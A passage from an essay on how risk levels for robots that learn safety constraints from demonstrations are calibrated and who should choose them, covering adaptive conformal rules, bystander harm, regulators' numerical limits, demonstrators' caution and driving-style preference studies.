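| 50% | 23.4% | −2.17 | 4.9% | −2.02 |
| 20% | 10.5% | −2.10 | 2.4% | −1.83 |
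| 10% | 6.0% | −2.06 | 1.5% | −1.91 |
| 1% | 0.9% | −1.94 | 0.3% | −1.88 |

Both rules kept violations below the target, partly because a prediction can miss its margin without the car breaking the constraint. Comparing the rules at the same target mostly shows that the cost-aware rule is more cautious, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it is better because it has far fewer violations at every target. At a target of 1%, the standard rule has fewer violations, a lower average severity and a slightly better score than the cost-aware rule at 10%. In this task, a user could have got much the same benefit from the standard rule by entering a smaller δ.

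Long-run guarantees also provide little assurance about the first few steps. Under the standard rule, with a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 10%, the miss rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 19/T. That allows a miss rate of 29% over the first 100 steps, and the bound takes 1,900 steps to fall to one percentage point. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the margin fluctuate more.

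Adaptive rules need feedback on violations, which is a serious problem for inferred constraints. Wu and colleagues assume the controller can measure the true constraint after each step. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a similar rule for choosing experiments, which also depends on observing each violation. A robot that crosses a limit it cannot observe may receive no signal, in which case its working level would keep rising.

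Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, get around this by using a learned safety estimate as feedback. Their controller predicts how safe the next state will be and compares this with the estimate it makes after arriving. If its predictions have been too optimistic, it switches to a safer fallback policy sooner. In simulated driving and navigation, it had fewer violations than a fixed switching threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee, however, limits how often the task policy leads to states that the learned estimate rates as unsafe. If the estimate is wrong about a state both before and after the robot arrives, the controller records no error, whatever actually happens.

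Even with perfect feedback, an adaptive rule can be a poor choice. Suppose the corridor's limit is at 7 m, and the robot drives there every day and learns after each trip whether it crossed. If it updates only the risk level δₜ, that level rises after every safe trip until the robot crosses again, and it ends up crossing the same fixed limit on 10% of its trips. After the first crossing, the robot should instead update its belief about where the limit is.

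## Deciding who sets the level

Calibration can keep a robot's violation rate at or below δ, but somebody has to choose δ. That choice determines how much reward the robot gives up to avoid one violation, and the people who benefit from the reward are often not the people a violation hurts.

### The price inside a risk level

Suppose each metre in the corridor is worth 1 and crossing the limit costs H, however far past it the robot goes. Driving further earns 1 per metre and raises the chance of crossing by φ(z)/2 per metre, where the 2 is the standard deviation of the robot's belief. The best stopping point is where the extra expected harm cancels the extra reward:

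φ(z)/2 = 1/H

| Cost of a crossing, H | Best δ | Stopping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12% | 7.65 m |
| 100 | 0.72% | 5.11 m |
| 1,000 | 0.057% | 3.49 m |

Anyone who sets δ also sets H = 2/φ(z), the slope of the frontier at that point. At a δ of 10%, avoiding a crossing is worth about 11 m of progress; at 1% it is worth 75 m, and at 0.1%, 594 m. Applied to the corridor, the confidence levels of 70–80% that worked best for Subramanian and colleagues in simulation would make avoiding a crossing worth only 6 or 7 m. That may be acceptable for a simulated walker, but it would be hard to defend for a car.

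The same δ implies a different trade-off between crossings and progress under different beliefs. If more demonstrations halve the standard deviation to 1 m, setting δ = 1% treats a crossing as equivalent to 37 m of lost progress instead of 75 m. A user who thinks a crossing is equally bad in both cases should tighten δ to about 0.46% once the belief is narrower, because caution then sacrifices less progress.

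H is useful for checking what a δ implies, but like any penalty, it can't replace the constraint, because the robot can violate the constraint and accept the penalty. At H = 10, driving to the end of any corridor longer than about 16.4 m is better for the robot than stopping at 7.65 m. If H is 5 or less, the robot never benefits from stopping.

The harm assigned to a crossing also depends on who calculates it. Suppose a crossing does 1,000 units of harm, of which 100 fall on the operator and 900 on a bystander. An operator who counts only their own share picks a δ of 0.72% instead of 0.057%. The robot then drives 1.6 m further and crosses the limit almost 13 times as often. On average, the operator gains about 1 unit per corridor and the bystander loses about 6. A fine of 1,000 that the authorities collect for only one crossing in ten gives the operator the same incentive.

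### Who "the user" is

Papers on these methods mostly let the user choose the risk level. Subramanian and colleagues expect people to choose a confidence level that fits their "risk profiles", and recommend a high one for safety-critical uses such as driving. They don't discuss whose profile should count when the risk falls on someone other than the user.

Prinster and colleagues have the user declare a tolerated violation rate, δ. They argue that users know what outcome they want, but with most algorithms they have to choose an internal setting, such as a penalty weight, and learn what it does by trial and error. This is a good reason to specify δ instead of a penalty weight, but it doesn't establish that the user should be the one to choose it.

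The fullest case for user choice comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They want users to define both the unwanted behaviour and its highest admissible probability, and designers to carry the burden of meeting that definition. Formally, the algorithm a must satisfy:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is the user's measure of unwanted behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising solution and the rest to test it. If the solution fails the test, it reports that it found no solution.

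In their medical example, an algorithm adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The unwanted behaviour is returning a treatment that makes low blood sugar more common than the current treatment does. The algorithm never did this in 200 simulated trials, which rules out a rate above about 1.5% in that simulator. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The case for letting users choose the risk level is strongest here, assuming the patient is the user, because the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk.

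Their other main example predicts the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. The user requires that the average prediction errors for men and women stay within 0.05 grade points of each other, with δ at 5%. If a university used these predictions to select students, it would choose the definition of fairness and the δ, and the errors would affect the applicants. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the argument, defines the user as the person who creates the agent, so "the user decides" can mean that the developer decides.

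This δ also differs slightly from a violation rate per run because it limits the chance that unlucky data lead the algorithm to a bad solution. If doctors used the method for 1,000 patients at δ = 5%, an average of up to 50 could get a treatment that makes low blood sugar more common, and they would be on it every day.

The framework suits inferred constraints in one respect, because users only have to recognise unwanted behaviour, without giving a formula for it. But Thomas and colleagues say it doesn't cover behaviour the user never considered. This is a large exception when the robot is inferring rules because nobody could list them.

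### Developers and drivers

The best argument for letting the developer set the risk level is that usually only the developer has the test data to check the real violation rate. If the belief is too narrow, a stated δ of 0.1% can be a real violation rate of 2%, and a driver who picks 0.1% from a menu has no way of finding out.

The argument against letting the developer set the level is that the developer may not bear the consequences of violations. A dispute over Tesla's driver-assistance system is a useful case, although its settings control speed and driving style, not the risk level for an inferred constraint. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that drivers could once set their own top speed. Since version 14, released in 2025, they have had to choose one of five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which also affect how often the car overtakes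 and changes lanes.

A software update can considerably change how the car drives in each profile. Some owners complain that "Standard" is too fast, while others have seen "Mad Max" drive below the speed limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, considers the top-speed setting bad design and has more or less confirmed that the company has no plans to bring it back, though drivers still pay the speeding fines. The company says it is working to fit the driving to each driver's preferences.

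The US road safety regulator asked Tesla about the "Mad Max" profile after drivers reported that it could exceed posted speed limits, as Reuters reported in *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). The regulator also said the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025).

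Tesla decides what a profile does, and the driver picks one and is responsible for the result. Pedestrians have no say. A numerical δ would at least give the driver a setting that means the same thing after every update and that an outsider could test.

Drivers also know things that the developer doesn't, such as how much a few minutes matter today. It is less clear whether they want to set the risk level. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, mostly in Germany, about how much autonomy an in-car assistant should have. For most actions, people wanted it to make suggestions or ask for approval. Changing the driving mode averaged 1.73 on the autonomy scale and overtaking 1.48, compared with 2.77 for giving a weather update. But adjusting the seat scored 1.58, lower than changing the driving mode, so people don't seem to want control only over risky decisions.

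### The people at risk

Bystanders have the strongest moral claim to set the level, because they bear the harm and often get nothing in return. They also know things that nobody else can supply, such as what speed they will tolerate from a quadcopter flying near them. Feldman and colleagues point out that this speed may vary from person to person.

Somebody who gains nothing from the robot's progress has no reason to accept any risk. In the formula, a metre of progress is worth zero to them, so the best δ is zero and the robot stays at the start. Bystanders can set a sensible level only if they share the benefit or take into account the benefit to others.

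They will also disagree with one another. The feasibility score of Subramanian and colleagues is the share of people who would judge a lane change safe, but the method estimates it from expert demonstrations, so it reflects only the drivers' views. Even a perfect estimate of 80% would not settle whether to overrule the other 20%, and those people might be the cyclists.

### Numbers from regulators

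A regulator can weigh both sides and speak for people who can't be found in advance. Some regulators already publish numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers. European guidance for large aircraft sets limits by severity. A system failure with major effects should happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

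These limits don't translate directly into δ. Suppose a person regularly stands just past the limit in a corridor, the robot makes ten trips a day, and each crossing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. If the robot is wrong about the limit, it crosses on every trip, and the person's annual risk is 31%. A δ of about 0.03% would meet the British limit for the public when risk is averaged over all corridors, but people in the few corridors where the robot is wrong would still face an annual risk of 31%.

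A regulator who wants to protect each individual therefore needs a second rule, such as requiring the operator to detect a crossing and stop the robot. Checking δ would be slow, since ruling out a violation rate above 0.03% takes about 9,200 independent cases without a violation. Because the trade-off between caution and violations differs from site to site, a single national δ would be needlessly strict in some places and too lax in others.

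### The demonstrators' margin

The people who recorded the demonstrations have already made part of the choice. If they kept well clear of the real limit, the data already reflects their caution, and a strict δ adds more.

Suppose the real limits average 12 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m, but careful demonstrators behave as if the limits were 2 m closer. The robot then infers an average of 10 m, with the same standard deviation. A user who sets δ = 10% sends it to 7.44 m, where the real chance of crossing the limit is 1.1%. With the demonstrators' margin removed, the same δ would allow 9.44 m. The user meant to count a crossing as a loss of about 11 m of progress but has ended up counting it as a loss of about 68 m.

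A cautious labeller can also make the alarm stricter in two ways, by marking states further from the danger and by lowering the permitted miss rate. Feldman and colleagues note that a person who stops unsafe flights can do so early, and that the learned region will reflect that person's caution. Stopping more flights lowers the permitted miss rate, which was 9.6% in their hardware test. If only half of the stopped flights would have ended in a crash, a calculation based on crashes alone would have allowed 19.2%.

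Some margins in the data are legitimate, however. A following distance that allows for a lorry's brakes is part of the rule for anyone driving that lorry. The duplication arises when the demonstrator's margin and δ both cover ignorance of the same limit, or when the margin covers a human weakness, such as slow reactions, that the robot doesn't share. A team can check for this by measuring the real limit at a few sites, or by asking labellers to mark the failure itself and, separately, the point where they became worried.

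Demonstrators know the unwritten rules, and if the whole choice is left to them, nobody has to name a probability. But they chose their margins to suit their own vehicle and how rushed they were, usually without knowing that a robot would copy them. There is also decent evidence that people want a machine to drive differently from the way they do.

### Can people say how much caution they want?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. Later, the students rode in simulated cars that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. They didn't know that one was theirs. On average they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80–93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46–67% were wrong about which one that was.

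The statistical test treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.012 suggests. Six of the 15 preferred their own style on every task. Still, later studies had similar results. In *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove manually in a simulator and then chose a following distance for adaptive cruise control, generally a longer one than they had kept themselves. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some wanted a car that drove as they did.

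Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust an automated car's settings on a simulated motorway. The car then drove more slowly and smoothly than they had when driving themselves, left longer gaps and kept its lane better. Some of the difference probably comes from the controller, since a computer tends to hold its lane more steadily than a person under any setting. Everyone also drove manually first, so practice may have contributed.

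Shah and colleagues also report, based on negative similarity scores, that most people's chosen style was often the inverse of their manual one. This may be an artefact. If they standardised the two sets of drives together, a uniform shift towards caution would put everyone's manual drive on one side of the average and their automated drive on the other. The scores would then be negative even if the boldest drivers had also chosen the boldest automated styles.

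These results suggest that a constraint inferred from manual driving may be looser than passengers want. A strict δ would then make up for a missing margin instead of duplicating one. But passengers in a simulator have no real destination to reach, so they gain almost nothing by saving a minute, and that alone would push their choice towards caution. The 2024 study also raises the possibility that people will accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology, in which case a level chosen today will need to be reconsidered.

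None of these studies asked people for a probability. People chose speeds, gaps and styles after experiencing them, which is easier. The largest study here, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), collected 141,628 ratings of driving clips from 2,164 people on a scale from 0 to 10. Such ratings can show which scenes feel more dangerous, but they aren't probabilities and don't measure how much danger people find acceptable.

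Another approach avoids the question by learning from corrections. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a cruise control that adjusts its speed at each place where the driver uses a pedal. After each drive, it moves its speed there about halfway toward the driver's, allowing for slow and exaggerated reactions. If the driver keeps correcting to the same speed, three drives close about seven eighths of the gap. In a simulator test with 43 people, satisfaction rose significantly and drivers intervened less.

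The system's weakness is that it learns only the driver's preferred trade-off between caution and violations, not anyone else's. The original cruise control follows the legal speed limit unless the driver adds an offset, such as 5 km/h, and it discards the offset when the limit next changes. The learning version stores the offset and applies it on the next trip.

### Ceilings, curves and separate levels

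An obvious fix is a ceiling that the driver's choices can't exceed. In the bystander example, a regulator who capped δ at 0.057% would stop the operator from acting on the incentive to take 13 times the risk, and anyone who wanted more caution could still have it. If passengers do prefer cautious machines, a ceiling would rarely frustrate them. The settings below the ceiling still need to be closely spaced, because in the study by Saljoqi and colleagues, people felt less safe when none of the three available following distances matched what they wanted.

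A regulator could instead charge operators for each violation and let them choose δ. Operators could then adjust δ to each site, because they know what progress is worth there. But this depends on someone noticing the violations, which is often hard when constraints are inferred. A ceiling on δ suits inferred constraints better, because the regulator can test it beforehand at sites where surveyors have measured the real limit.

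Whoever makes the choice will probably do it better with the curve in front of them than with a box marked δ. For 1,000 corridors, it could look like this:

| Change in δ | Progress given up | Crossings avoided | Progress given up per crossing avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 1% | 2,090 m | 90 | 23 m |
| 1% to 0.1% | 1,528 m | 9 | 170 m |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 1,258 m | 0.9 | 1,400 m |

Someone who would give up 23 m to prevent a crossing, but not 170 m, has chosen a risk level of roughly 1% without having to name a probability.

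These figures could mislead because they come from the robot's estimate of the limits. If the real limits vary 1.5 times as much as estimated, the first two steps avoid 136 and 41 crossings, at 15 m and 37 m for each one. Caution then takes much less distance per crossing avoided than the table suggests, and a reader who trusts the table could decide against it. The display should therefore use violation rates from tests wherever they exist.

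Conformal guarantees normally assume that the user fixed δ before seeing the calibration results. A team that shows people the calibrated curve and then lets them choose a level should therefore recalibrate on fresh data, or use bounds that hold for every row at once, as Campi and Garatti do. The method of Prinster and colleagues works with policies that are already trained, so a team can change the level later without retraining them, and two hospitals could use the same pair of policies at different tolerances.

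Different harms can also have different risk levels, as in aviation. Suppose a robot annoys people if it passes a point that averages 10 m and may injure someone if it passes a point that averages 14 m, both with a standard deviation of 2 m. The penalty is 10 for an annoyance and 1,000 for an injury. A single δ of 0.057% for both harms stops the robot at 3.49 m. With a δ of 12% for annoyance and 0.057% for injury, the robot can go to 7.49 m, where the injury limit stops it.

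This also makes the choice easier to divide. A regulator could set the level for injuries, and the people who share the building could set the level for annoyance. But this requires separate records for injuries and annoyance. In the quadcopter test, a single miss rate covered every kind of flight that the researcher stopped.
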